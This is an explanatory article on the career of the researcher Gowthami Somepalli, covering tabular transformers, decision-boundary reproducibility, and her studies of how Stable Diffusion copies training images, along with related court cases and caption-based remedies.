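# Gowthami Somepalli: Career and Research on Copying and Style in Image Generators

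## Education, work in industry and first research, 2006 to 2022

Gowthami Somepalli is a machine learning researcher who studies image generators, programs that make pictures from written descriptions. She earned her doctorate in computer science at the University of Maryland, College Park, and has built image generators at Adobe Firefly since 2025. She is known mainly for a December 2022 study in which she and four colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator, sometimes reproduces pictures from its training data almost unchanged. Her later papers examine the causes of this copying and the imitation of artists' styles. Somepalli writes on her homepage that people have called her "that memorization girl". She says in a University of Maryland news story, *Four Ph.D. Students Honored with Ann G. Wylie Dissertation Fellowship*, that the research came up in the lawsuit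 over Stable Diffusion and that Stability AI, the company that makes the generator, drew on it for a later version.

### Engineering, a start-up and Flipkart

Somepalli studied mechanical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras from August 2006 to December 2011, in a combined bachelor's and master's course with Raghu Prakash as her adviser. The earliest job on her CV, from 2015 to 2017, is at Poolka Technologies, a Bengaluru company she co-founded. (Gust's *Poolka*, an entry in a directory of start-ups, gives the founding date as January 2016.) Poolka offered image search and photo tagging to online shops. It also built Fairi, a chatbot that recommended clothes based on social media trends and what the user already owned. More than 2,000 people tried the test version. Somepalli says she turned to machine learning during these years.

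She then spent 2017 and 2018 as a business manager at Flipkart, an Indian online retailer, where she ran demand forecasting for televisions. According to her CV, she cut overstocking by 15% and potential sales lost to out-of-stock items by 10% within six months of joining. She also lists a company award for business growth.

Somepalli writes on her homepage that she worked in industry for eight years before her doctorate, in product and engineering roles, but her CV lists jobs only from 2015 to 2018. Neither document lists an employer before Poolka.

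### Maryland and the recurring co-authors

Somepalli began the doctorate in August 2019. Her adviser, Tom Goldstein, trained as a mathematician at UCLA. The University of Maryland describes his research as lying at the intersection of machine learning and optimization. Several members of his group studied the security of training data, meaning what can go wrong when a model learns from unchecked material.

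Two of her early papers came from other collaborations. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Adversarial Mirrored AutoEncoders*, Somepalli, Wu and colleagues (2020) detected unusual images by how well a network could rebuild them. They trained it against a second network that received each image paired with its reconstruction, so that a cat rebuilt as an aeroplane would count as a failure. In *Prioritizing and characterizing functionally relevant genes across human tissues*, Somepalli, Sahoo and colleagues (2021) combined gene activity data with maps of protein interactions to predict which genes matter to how each of 30 tissues works.

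Her work with Jonas Geiping and Micah Goldblum, who both co-authored the later copying studies, began in February 2021 with a paper on data poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately corrupts training data. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) generated poisoned examples during training and mixed them into each batch to make the model insensitive to them. Geiping was then at the University of Siegen. He later became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Maryland, which records his move to a faculty post at the ELLIS Institute and MPI-IS in Germany. Goldblum earned his doctorate in mathematics at Maryland and later went to New York University.

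Abhinav Shrivastava, a computer vision researcher at Maryland, first co-authored a paper with Somepalli in November 2021. In that paper, *PatchGame*, Gupta, Somepalli and colleagues (2021) trained one network to encode the important patches of an image as discrete symbols and another to match the symbols to a different view of the same image. Vasu Singla, a fellow student in Goldstein's group, was the last of these co-authors to join her. ML Anthology's publication list shows the copying study as their first paper together.

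The University of Maryland lists her as a 2021 recipient of the Kulkarni Foundation Summer Research Fellowship, which its donor intended for IIT graduates continuing their studies at Maryland. She also received an Amazon fellowship and, late in her doctorate, the Ann G. Wylie Dissertation Fellowship, which includes a $15,000 stipend. In the summer of 2022 she was an intern at Amazon's AWS AI division in Pasadena. Somepalli says she worked on reducing "regression" with model soups. A model soup is a single network made by averaging the weights of several, and regression here most likely means errors that an updated model makes where its predecessor was right.

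### SAINT: attention across the rows of a table

In *SAINT* (2021), Somepalli, Goldblum and colleagues adapted the transformer, the network design behind language models, to data in tables. Banks and hospitals keep much of their data this way, with a row for each customer or patient and a column for each attribute. Neural networks had long done worse on such data than boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. Tables mix numbers with categories, and the order of their columns has no meaning, so methods that exploit word order or neighbouring pixels do not transfer to them.

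A transformer's central operation is attention. The network holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every item in a set and updates each vector with a weighted average over all the items. It computes the weights from the vectors, so related items count for more. SAINT applies attention twice.

SAINT first turns every cell of a row into a vector of *d* numbers, using a separate small layer for each numerical column, and adds one extra vector that will carry the prediction. Attention then runs across the columns of the row, so the vector for a patient's age, for example, takes in information from the vector for blood pressure. The second operation, which the team introduced and named intersample attention, joins the *n* vectors of a row into one long vector of *n* × *d* numbers, runs attention over all the rows in the current batch, and cuts the long vectors back into *n* pieces. When a cell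 is noisy or missing, the model can then use information from similar rows. This resembles nearest-neighbour classification, which gives a case the label of the cases most similar to it, but SAINT learns from the data how to measure similarity.

For tables with few labels, Somepalli and her co-authors added a pre-training stage. They corrupted each row by swapping in cells from another row and blending its vectors with those of a third row. They then trained the network to match each corrupted row to its original and to reconstruct the original cells.

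The team tested SAINT on 16 public datasets of 200 to 495,141 rows. For the 14 with a yes-or-no outcome, they reported AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. They compared SAINT with TabTransformer, an earlier transformer for tables, and with XGBoost and CatBoost, which use boosted trees. The average scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Method | 50 labelled rows | All training rows labelled |
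|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 78.13 | 91.06 |
| CatBoost | 84.08 | 90.73 |
| TabTransformer | 82.41 | 90.86 |
| SAINT, column attention only | 85.14 | 92.59 |
| SAINT, row attention only | 83.93 | 93.09 |
| SAINT, both | 85.78 | 93.13 |
| SAINT, both, with pre-training | 86.91 | 92.99 |

Row attention, the paper's main idea, accounts for only about half a point of the average lead when all labels are available. Column attention alone already beats the tree-based models. A good part of the gain seems to come from the separate layer for each numerical column. When the team added only that to TabTransformer, its average in their own runs rose from 89.38 to 91.72. Row attention helped most on wide tables with few rows. On Arcene, which has 200 rows and 783 columns, row attention alone scored 92.75 and column attention alone scored 86.88, although plain logistic regression reached 91.59. Pre-training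 helped when labels were scarce and made no useful difference otherwise.

The paper also reports that at least one of the three SAINT variants beat every baseline on 13 of the 16 datasets, though this count gives SAINT three chances on each dataset. Somepalli and colleagues warned practitioners that they had tuned the method for these benchmarks and that it might not work as well elsewhere. Later comparisons partly support this warning. In *Attention versus Contrastive Learning of Tabular Data* (2024), SAINT had the best score among attention-based and contrastive methods on nine of 14 hard datasets but only four of 14 easy ones, and it ran out of memory on three. *MultiTab* (2025) also points to the heavy computation that row attention requires on large datasets and to unstable training where the signal is weak.

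### Can a network learn the same model twice?

Training a neural network starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. It is harder to tell whether the two networks also behave differently, because two classifiers can agree on nearly every test image and still disagree on the inputs that lie between those images. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues examined these in-between inputs in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (2022), which they presented as a talk at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference.

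A classifier assigns a class to every possible input, which divides the space of all possible images into regions separated by decision boundaries. That space has a dimension for every pixel value, so a plot can show only a slice of it. Most slices show little of interest because the interesting structure lies near real images. The paper contains a proof that a network whose output varies smoothly gives almost the same output for nearly all images made of random pixels.

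The team therefore drew three images *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The differences *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₃ − *x*₁ span a plane through all three images, and every point on it is a blend of them. The program feeds a grid of these blends to the classifier and colours each point by the predicted class.

To compare two trained networks, the team measured the share of grid points on which both predict the same class:

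R(θ₁, θ₂) = average over triplets of (points with the same prediction ÷ all points)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks. Each estimate used 500 triplets with 2,500 points apiece, or 1.25 million points.

Two runs of ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network (one that slides small filters over the picture), agreed on 83.74% of points with the standard training method. Agreement was 75.13% for the vision transformer and 66.51% for MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. Convolutional networks of different designs drew similar boundaries, whereas the other families differed from them and from each other. Wider networks were more reproducible, and the widest in the study scored highest. Sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favours solutions little affected by small changes in the weights, raised ResNet-18's agreement to 87.22%. It did not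 always improve accuracy, and the vision transformer's fell from 75.49% to 74.72%.

So the answer to the title's question is largely yes, for wide convolutional networks. The score measures agreement on blends that no camera would produce, so a disagreement there may not matter for any real photograph. But it detects differences that test accuracy doesn't show, and the second half of the paper uses it to study a known puzzle.

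In double descent, a network's error on new images first falls as the network grows, then rises, as classical statistics predicts for a model that overfits, and then falls again past a certain size. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the network is just large enough to fit all its training examples. Somepalli and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 whose width *k* ran from 1 to the standard 64, with 20% of the training labels deliberately wrong. The error peaked at *k* = 10. At that width the plots broke up into many small regions, whose positions no longer matched between two runs. The number of connected regions, counted over 1,000 triplets, also peaked sharply at the threshold.

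The wrong labels could have raised the test error directly, since a network that fits a mislabelled image must surround it with a patch of wrong answers. Alternatively, the boundaries could have been unstable in ways that fitting the data does not require. To compare these explanations, the team measured how far each image lay from the edge of its region. Beyond *k* = 10 this distance grew even for the mislabelled images, so the patches of wrong answers were getting larger while the test error fell. This suggests that instability was the main cause. The widest networks fitted almost every wrong label and still classified new images well, which shows that a network can memorise individual training examples without any effect on its test score that would reveal it.

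### Diffusion models, captions and descriptors

From late 2022 Somepalli's main subject was a network that produces images instead of labelling them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, the program takes an image and mixes it with random noise:

noisy image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise

The number *a* varies from almost 1, where the picture is barely changed, to almost 0, where only noise remains. The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between this prediction and the noise actually added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this for dozens of steps. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed form of the image and expands the result at the end.

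No step in the training procedure stores images. But a network that has memorized a training image can predict the noise added to it very accurately, because the noise can be calculated exactly from the original and the noisy version.

Text conditioning uses a caption to guide the process. A separate network turns the caption into vectors, which the denoising network takes as an additional input. The model is trained on images with their original captions, and the user's prompt takes the caption's place when the model is used. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a public collection of billions of web images and their accompanying text. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as images of one kind of subject, and it takes far less computation than training from scratch.

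Researchers use descriptors to compare generated pictures with billions of training images, because nobody can do this by eye and a pixel-by-pixel comparison fails as soon as a copy is shifted or recoloured. A descriptor is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image. Two images count as similar if their lists, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction. Which images count as similar depends on how the network was trained. One descriptor may group all pictures of dogs, while another may match only copies of the same photograph.

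Memorization means that a model retains specific training examples, whether or not it ever outputs them. Content replication means that a generated image contains an object or background that is identical, apart from minor changes, to one in a training image. A search of a model's output can find replication, but finding none does not prove that the model has memorized nothing, because a different prompt or starting noise might still reproduce a training image.

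## Finding copied training images in Stable Diffusion, 2022 and 2023

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) searched the output of several diffusion models for material from the models' training images. They defined content replication as the appearance of an object identical to one in a training image, apart from differences that data augmentation could explain, such as the flips, crops and colour shifts that programs apply to training images for variety.

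The team chose objects because intellectual property disputes are likely to concern them. They left out style because it is highly subjective to judge, imitating it does not usually count as infringement, and many ordinary photographs have no clear style. They called the definition informal. How close a match must be to count as a copy depends partly on the viewer and partly on the subject, since two photographs of bananas can look alike when neither is a copy.

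### Choosing a detector

No labelled collection of such copies existed, so the team made five. For the first, they pasted square patches from one photograph into another. For two more, they kept part of a photograph, either a small square or a triangular half, and had a diffusion model fill in the rest. For the last two, they cut out an object or a background along its outline, altered it with flips, blurring or colour changes, and pasted it into a new picture. The triangles and outlines mattered because vision transformers process images in square patches, which might make square copies unusually easy for them to detect. The team also used five existing image retrieval datasets, in which a correct match might show the same building, product or species of bird.

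They ran ten descriptors on these ten datasets. For each query image, a descriptor ranks the other images by their similarity to it. The score, mean average precision, is 100 if the correct matches always come first. Three descriptors did best overall: SSCD, a network built to detect altered copies; DINO, a vision transformer that learned from unlabelled images; and Swin, a transformer trained to classify images. Averaging the published scores over each group of five datasets gives these results.

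| Descriptor | Existing retrieval datasets | Artificial copies | Average rank among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 32.6 | 83.7 | 4.2 |
| DINO with split-product | 32.6 | 76.0 | 4.1 |
| Swin | 50.0 | 35.8 | 4.1 |

Swin and SSCD have nearly equal average ranks, but Swin is good at recognising objects of the same kind and poor at finding copies. SSCD's score of only 2.00 on the bird dataset is not a defect in a copy detector, because two birds of the same species are not copies of each other. SSCD's lead on four of the five sets of artificial copies is a better reason to trust it than its overall ranking.

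The split-product in the table is a measure the team built to detect partial copies. The usual way to compare two descriptors is the inner product, which multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results, so it compares the images as wholes. Suppose a generated picture takes a car from one training image and a tree from another. A detector should place the picture very close to both. But by the triangle inequality, the distance between the two training images cannot exceed the sum of their distances from the generated picture, so the detector would also have to place them close together, although they share nothing.

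The split-product cuts each descriptor into chunks, takes the inner product of each pair of chunks in the same position, and keeps only the highest result. Here is an example with two chunks of two numbers each:

- generated image: [(1, 0), (0, 1)]
- car image: [(1, 0), (1, 0)]
- tree image: [(0, 1), (0, 1)]

The generated image and the car image match in the first chunk, where the product is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but not in the second, where it is 0. Their score is the higher value, 1. The generated image and the tree image match in the second chunk, so they also score 1. The car and tree images match in neither chunk, so they score 0. An ordinary inner product, with each descriptor scaled to length 1, would give only 0.5 for each of the two real matches.

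The split-product also gives high scores more easily, because a single good chunk is enough. The team found that DINO with split-product matched images with related content, while SSCD required closer pixel agreement. For one generated picture of a woman in a dress, the ten best SSCD matches were all copies of the same training image, while DINO's were more varied.

### Faces, flowers and ImageNet

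The team began with small models, training one on 300 celebrity faces and another on 3,000, and using an existing model trained on the full set of 30,000. They generated 10,000 faces with each model and found the training image closest to each face. As a baseline, they measured how closely the training images resembled one another. If the generated faces resemble the training images more closely than those images resemble each other, the model is probably copying.

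Most faces from the 300-image model were extremely similar to a training image. The 3,000-image model also produced blatant copies, but infrequently. With the full dataset, the generated faces' scores largely overlapped with the baseline, and even the closest matches were similar but not identical. The trend was the same for flower photographs, except that a model trained on only 1,083 images could already produce small variations of its own.

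The comparison between the models trained on 300 and 3,000 faces is fairly well controlled. Both went through their data 4,000 times, so repetition does not explain why the 3,000-face model copied less, although the learning rate and batch size differed. The full-dataset model came from an outside source, and its training may have differed in other ways.

The team next examined a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into classes. This model takes a class name as input instead of a caption. They generated 1,000 images for each of 100 classes. No score exceeded 0.65, and among the highest-scoring images they found close resemblances but no exact copies. Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas scored highest. Classes whose training images looked alike tended to score higher (the correlation was 0.6), so high scores here may reflect a lack of variety in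 the subject.

### Nine thousand captions

These results could suggest that copying disappears with enough data, so the team also tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on more than 2 billion images and then trained further on 600 million that a filter had selected for quality. Their computers couldn't store and search all of these images, so they searched a subset of 12 million, called LAION Aesthetics v2 6+. They drew 9,000 captions at random from that subset, generated one image from each without discarding any, and used SSCD to find each image's closest match in the subset.

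About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, had a similarity score above 0.5, and Somepalli and colleagues saw a significant amount of copying among these. For instance, the caption of a painting of a castle produced a picture that matched an advertisement for a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan, except that the painting was different. In other cases, only the background came from the training image.

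None of the generated pictures matched the image whose caption the team had used, but some captions contained phrases that led the model to copy a different training image. When the team added "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt, about 20% of the results contained one particular sofa from LAION, whatever painting the rest of the prompt described. The team also started with a prompt for Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* and removed words until only "A painting of a Wave" remained. Every version of the prompt still produced a wave shaped like Hokusai's. Prompts that named famous paintings and their artists often reproduced the paintings, with varying accuracy.

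Repetition in the training data was an obvious suspect. Counting two images as duplicates when their SSCD score was above 0.95, the team compared three groups:

| Images from the searched subset | Average number of duplicates |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random images | 11.6 |
| Closest matches to 1,000 generated images | 3.1 |
| Close matches only (score above 0.5) | 34.1 |

The close matches had about three times as many duplicates as a random training image, while an ordinary closest match had fewer than a random image. Duplication therefore seems to go with copying rather than mere resemblance. The figure for close matches is probably based on few images, because a sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 of them at a rate of 1.88%.

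The team thought duplication did not fully explain the copying. Their small models copied from datasets that probably contained no duplicates. Also, repeating every image 1,000 times should not change the resulting model if the number of training updates stays the same. The important factor may be that some images appear much more often than others. The team suggested that this unevenness leads to copying when combined with text conditioning and enough training to overfit part of the data, and they tested this idea in their next paper.

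### What the 1.88% figure measures

The team described their results as an underestimate for two reasons. The search covered only the 12 million images, less than 0.6% of the training data, so it could not find copies of images outside that set. For example, Stable Diffusion can reproduce Edvard Munch's *The Scream*, which is among the 600 million images but not the 12 million. SSCD will also have missed some copies.

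But scaling the 1.88% figure up to the whole dataset doesn't correct it. Dividing it by 0.6%, the share of the dataset searched, gives a copying rate of over 300%, which is impossible. The captions came from the same 12 million images that were searched, so they probably led to matches there more often than other captions would have.

Captions from LAION may also raise the figure because they contain phrases that lead the model to reproduce training images. The team acknowledged this, but noted that no standard sample of typical prompts existed and that experienced users often include such phrases too, including "35mm" and artists' names. They later tried prompts from real users.

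The team chose the threshold of 0.5 by looking at results, and a score above it does not prove that an image is a copy. Some ImageNet pictures scored up to 0.65 without being copies. If those scores also came from SSCD, a few of the 170 images may only resemble training images. Sampling error matters less, at about 0.3 percentage points either way for 9,000 images. The figure is best understood as the share of images from one version of Stable Diffusion, given captions from its own training data, that closely resemble something in a small part of that data. It supports the claim that copying happens without anyone trying to cause it, but it is not a reliable estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

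### A stricter test

In January 2023, researchers from Google, DeepMind and three universities took a different approach in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023), asking what someone could recover by deliberately looking for memorized images. Writers often cite the paper as Carlini et al., after Nicholas Carlini, one of its three lead authors.

They counted an image as extracted only if the whole picture nearly matched a training image, pixel by pixel. They measured distance as the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values. This distance runs from 0 to 1, and they set the limit at 0.15. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

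Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if many attempts with the same caption give almost the same picture, the model has probably memorized it. The team selected the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, or 175 million in total. They flagged a caption when at least ten of its 500 pictures were nearly identical to one another. To avoid false matches between pictures that shared only a grey background, they divided each picture into 16 tiles and compared the tiles that differed most.

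The team extracted 94 images from Stable Diffusion this way. By eye, it also found 13 near-copies that missed the numerical limit. It reported a total of 109, although 94 and 13 make 107. Of the extracted images, 58% were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use. Most had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, but the team had looked only at heavily duplicated images, so it could not say much about the rest.

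Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model that was not open to the public, and extracted 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images. They concluded that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion. The two extraction rates are hard to compare, because Imagen's top 1,000 images are a more extreme selection than Stable Diffusion's top 350,000. A second experiment supports the conclusion more convincingly. Imagen reproduced three of the 500 training images least like any others, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual images. Each of the three appeared only once in Imagen's training data, so duplication is not necessary for copying, at least in Imagen.

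Ninety-four images out of 350,000 is about one in 3,700, far lower than 1.88%, but the two figures measure different things. The 94 are training images that the model reproduced whole, while the 1.88% is a share of generated pictures, many of which copy only an object or a background. A picture with a copied sofa under a new painting would count in Somepalli's study but not in the later one. Nasr and colleagues described Somepalli's study as being mainly about semantic similarity, or "style copying". This description is misleading, because the study's definition of copying excludes style and its main examples are copied objects and backgrounds.

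Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found a kind of copy that lies between the two standards. He called it a template verbatim. The model reproduces most of a training image but changes part of it, much like the room with the sofa. To recognise the copy, a detector has to find the original and mask out the changed part. Webster found template verbatims in newer systems, including some whose makers had removed duplicates from the training data, and extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4.

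### Press coverage and the courts

The press covered the Maryland study, including a TechCrunch article that quoted an unnamed co-author. People in the legal debate have also used it to support the view that copying is rare. The legal academic Despoina Farmaki cites it for the claim that memorization happens mostly when the same data appears repeatedly. She argues that the work of Carlini and his co-authors is not blanket evidence of infringement, because copyright law concerns actual reproduction. Her summary of the Maryland study omits its warning that repetition explains only part of the copying.

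Somepalli has said that her research came up in the lawsuit over Stable Diffusion, though more than one case fits that description. In January 2023, a month after the paper appeared, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in California. In their *Class Action Complaint*, they call image generators "21st-century collage tools". The paper only partly supports this description. Somepalli and her coauthors found that Stable Diffusion combined copied objects and backgrounds in some pictures, but they detected no copying in typical ones.

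Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the first complaint in October 2023, calling it "defective in numerous respects" in his *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike*. The artists amended it, and in May 2024 he announced that he intended to let their main copyright claims proceed. The Art Newspaper (2024) reported that he considered it plausible that versions of Stable Diffusion store copies of their work. The court has not yet ruled on whether this is true. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the copyright claims now cover Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The case has no trial date. The first expert reports are due on December 8, 2026, and a hearing on September 29, 2027 will address whether the case can go ahead as a class action and whether the judge can decide it without a trial.

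Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in the High Court in London. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith (2025) ruled on November 4, 2025 that the finished model does not store any of the copyright works and is therefore not an "infringing copy". She nevertheless accepted that the model could reproduce something it had memorized. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* explains that she found version 1 models often generated pictures with watermarks because of memorization and overfitting. There was evidence that British users had seen these watermarks with early versions but not with later ones.

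That distinction may not last. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*, reports that Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy". The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* contrasts the Getty ruling with one on memorization that the Munich Regional Court issued a week later in a very different case.

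The US Copyright Office published a report on AI training in May 2025. According to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training*, the Office's position is that there is evidence some models can output exact or substantially similar copies of training data, which raises concerns about infringement. The report does not bind courts.

Newer cases raise the same issues as the 2022 study. EVOX Productions has sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face over about 104,000 car photographs. Three of the defendants have responded by arguing, among other things, that the outputs copy only a photographic "look" (PayAuthors, *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit*, 2026). Somepalli and her co-authors drew the same line between content and style in their definition.

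Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, whose training data is not public. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) describes an order of September 29, 2026, that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 into storage that the studios' lawyers control. That would let the studios compare Midjourney's output with its full training data, whereas the Maryland team could search only a small part of LAION.

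## Why image generators copy, and defenses for language models, 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023) argued that the captions attached to training images play a similarly important role in copying to repeated images. The five researchers, who had also written the first copying study, tested ways to reduce copying by changing the captions.

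### Prompts from real users

This time the team took its prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by users, instead of from LAION captions. They gave 100,000 of these prompts, chosen at random, to Stable Diffusion 2.1 and used SSCD to compare each result with about 400 million training images, roughly 40% of the dataset. About 1.2% of the generated images had a similarity score above 0.5.

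Some of these copies came from prompts that had little to do with the training image. For example, a request for a flower made of fire produced a match for a picture captioned as Cattleya orchids. Other matches were false because SSCD, which was trained mostly on photographs, gave high scores to some cartoons and to pictures with simple textures. The team considered 1.2% an underestimate because SSCD also misses copies, but they did not report how many of the 1,200 matches were false, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

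The figure is lower than the first study's 1.88%, but the model, the prompts and the searched images had all changed, so the difference does not show that copying fell. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data with many duplicates removed, and user prompts are less likely than LAION captions to repeat the text attached to a training image. Both changes should lower the rate. But the team also searched over 30 times as many images, which gave each generated image more chances to match one. The result shows that copying happens with ordinary prompts and persists after many duplicates are removed from the training data.

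### Captions as keys

The team first searched 8 million LAION images for heavy repetition and found about 50 groups of at least 250 near-identical images each, some 45,000 images in total. They then prompted Stable Diffusion with 40 captions from each group. Version 1.4 copied the images of some groups, but only groups whose captions were also alike. Version 2.1 copied almost none of them.

To test causes directly, they had to train many models and compare them. They generated 4,000 images from each model and defined its dataset similarity score as the 95th percentile of the images' similarity scores, which 200 of the images exceed. An average would have been less useful because most images aren't copies, and their low scores would hide the few that are.

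To keep training costs down, the team fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets, including Imagenette, a set of ImageNet photographs from ten classes, and a random sample of 10,000 LAION images. Each run lasted 100,000 steps with 16 images per step, so a model trained on the LAION sample saw each image about 160 times. Because such heavy repetition encourages copying, the experiments can identify causes of copying but can't measure how much each contributes to copying in the full Stable Diffusion.

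In the first experiment, four Stable Diffusion models were fine-tuned on the same photographs with different captions. The first model's captions all read "An image". The second model's captions gave only the name of the class, and the third's were descriptions of each photograph written by BLIP, a captioning program. The fourth's were six random tokens (words or fragments of words), different for each photograph. All four models copied more than Stable Diffusion did before fine-tuning. The model with the single fixed caption copied least, and the one with BLIP descriptions copied most. Random captions were just as specific as descriptions but led to less copying, so captions seem to lead to the most copying when they are both specific and related to the picture.

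Somepalli and her co-authors compared specific captions to keys that retrieve particular images from the model's memory. If a description always accompanies the same photograph, the network can learn to produce that photograph whenever it receives the description, but a caption shared by thousands of photographs cannot single one out. The team found support for this explanation when they also trained the part of the model that turns captions into vectors. Copying increased further, especially with BLIP descriptions and random captions.

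Part of the difference may also be because the models that copied less had learned the dataset less well. The team measured image quality with FID, which compares generated images with the training images as a group and is lower for a closer match. The model with BLIP descriptions scored 17.74, and the other three scored between 39.8 and 47.4. However, a model that copies its training images also tends to get a good FID.

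In the next experiment, the team made some images several times as likely to appear during training. In one version each repeated image kept its caption, and in the other it appeared with any of 20 different BLIP captions. On the LAION sample, with repeated images five times as likely to appear, the dataset similarity score rose from 0.638 to 0.663 with fixed captions and fell to 0.576 with varied ones. More repetition with varied captions reduced copying further, though image quality fell somewhat.

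Varied captions increased copying in one experiment and reduced it in the other because the captions varied in different ways. In the first, each image had its own caption, which the model could reliably link to that image. In the second, each image had many captions, so no single caption appeared with it often enough for the model to form such a link.

### Remedies and later tests of them

The team tried to weaken the link between caption and image, either during training or when someone uses the finished model. The table gives the dataset similarity scores for models fine-tuned on the LAION sample. In the last column, duplicated images and their captions were five times as likely to appear.

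| Change to the captions | When | No duplicates | Images and captions duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 extra captions per image | Training | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Noise added to the caption's vectors | Training | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Whole captions replaced by random words | Training | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| A few random words added or swapped in | Training | 0.638 | 0.669 |
| Words from the caption repeated | Training | 0.614 | 0.644 |
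| Noise added to the caption's vectors | Use | 0.615 | 0.639 |
| A few random words added or swapped in | Use | 0.524 | 0.555 |
| Words from the caption repeated | Use | 0.576 | 0.602 |
| Random numbers added | Use | 0.556 | 0.568 |

Training with twenty extra captions per image reduced copying the most by a wide margin, and FID improved slightly, from 18.72 to 16.63. Adding random words did not help during training, but it was the most effective defense when generating images. For example, the prompt "Wall View 003" became "Wall disappointment View part senator 003 historian". The pictures then matched the original prompts slightly less well.

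The five authors advised developers to merge groups of duplicate images or give them new captions, and to consider leaving out very simple images. They also told readers to test these remedies for their own purposes before relying on them. In a statement on the paper's wider impact, they wrote that text-to-image models are "prone to violating intellectual property rights and causing harm to artists", even without users' knowledge. They argued that people will probably keep using these images whether or not anyone fixes the copying, so reducing it can prevent real harm.

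Within months, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported support for the caption account in *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models*. They repeated the fine-tuning setup with 10,000 LAION images and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the captions in more general terms. The dataset similarity score fell from 0.662 to 0.529. With extremely general captions of about five words, it fell to 0.449 and FID barely changed, which answers part of the worry about image quality.

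Somepalli later helped test the remedies that work at the time of use. She is the third of five authors of *SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025). *SolidMark* criticizes the dataset similarity score because it is a 95th percentile and can miss changes among the most extreme scores. If a model has a dataset similarity score of 0.55 and a remedy lowers its 100 closest copies from 0.9 to 0.6, the score stays at 0.55. The measure is also unsuited to ordinary use, where only 1.2% of images scored above 0.5, so the 95th percentile would miss all of them. It works in the fine-tuning experiments because copying is much more common there.

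SolidMark tests whether a model has memorized a particular image. Before training, the researchers add a thin border in a random shade of grey to each picture. After training, they give the model the picture without its border and have it fill in the border. Nothing in the picture reveals the shade, so a model that gets it right more often than chance must have memorized that image.

Kriplani and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 5,000 bordered images and tried four of the remedies that are applied when the model generates images. In the 2023 paper, these had lowered the dataset similarity score by 4% to 16%. In this test, the number of correctly recalled borders changed by less than 7% in either direction, which the team did not consider a meaningful reduction. But the test gives the model most of the original picture as a cue, so changing a few words of the prompt was unlikely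 to matter. The remedies make it harder for a prompt to retrieve a memorized image, but they do not remove it from the model. The team did not test the 20-caption remedy, which is meant to prevent memorization.

The random-word remedy also did poorly in a later comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Broken Memories* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the remedy reduced copying but lowered image quality. In one example, the model drifted back towards the memorized picture in later denoising steps.

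### Which images do models memorize?

Somepalli and her co-authors also noticed that models copied simple images more often. They measured an image's complexity by its file size after JPEG compression and by how varied its pixel values were. Among models trained on the LAION sample without duplicates, the correlations between complexity and similarity score were −0.29 and −0.32. The relationship is clear but explains only about a tenth of the variation in scores. Some of the effect may come from SSCD falsely matching simple textures.

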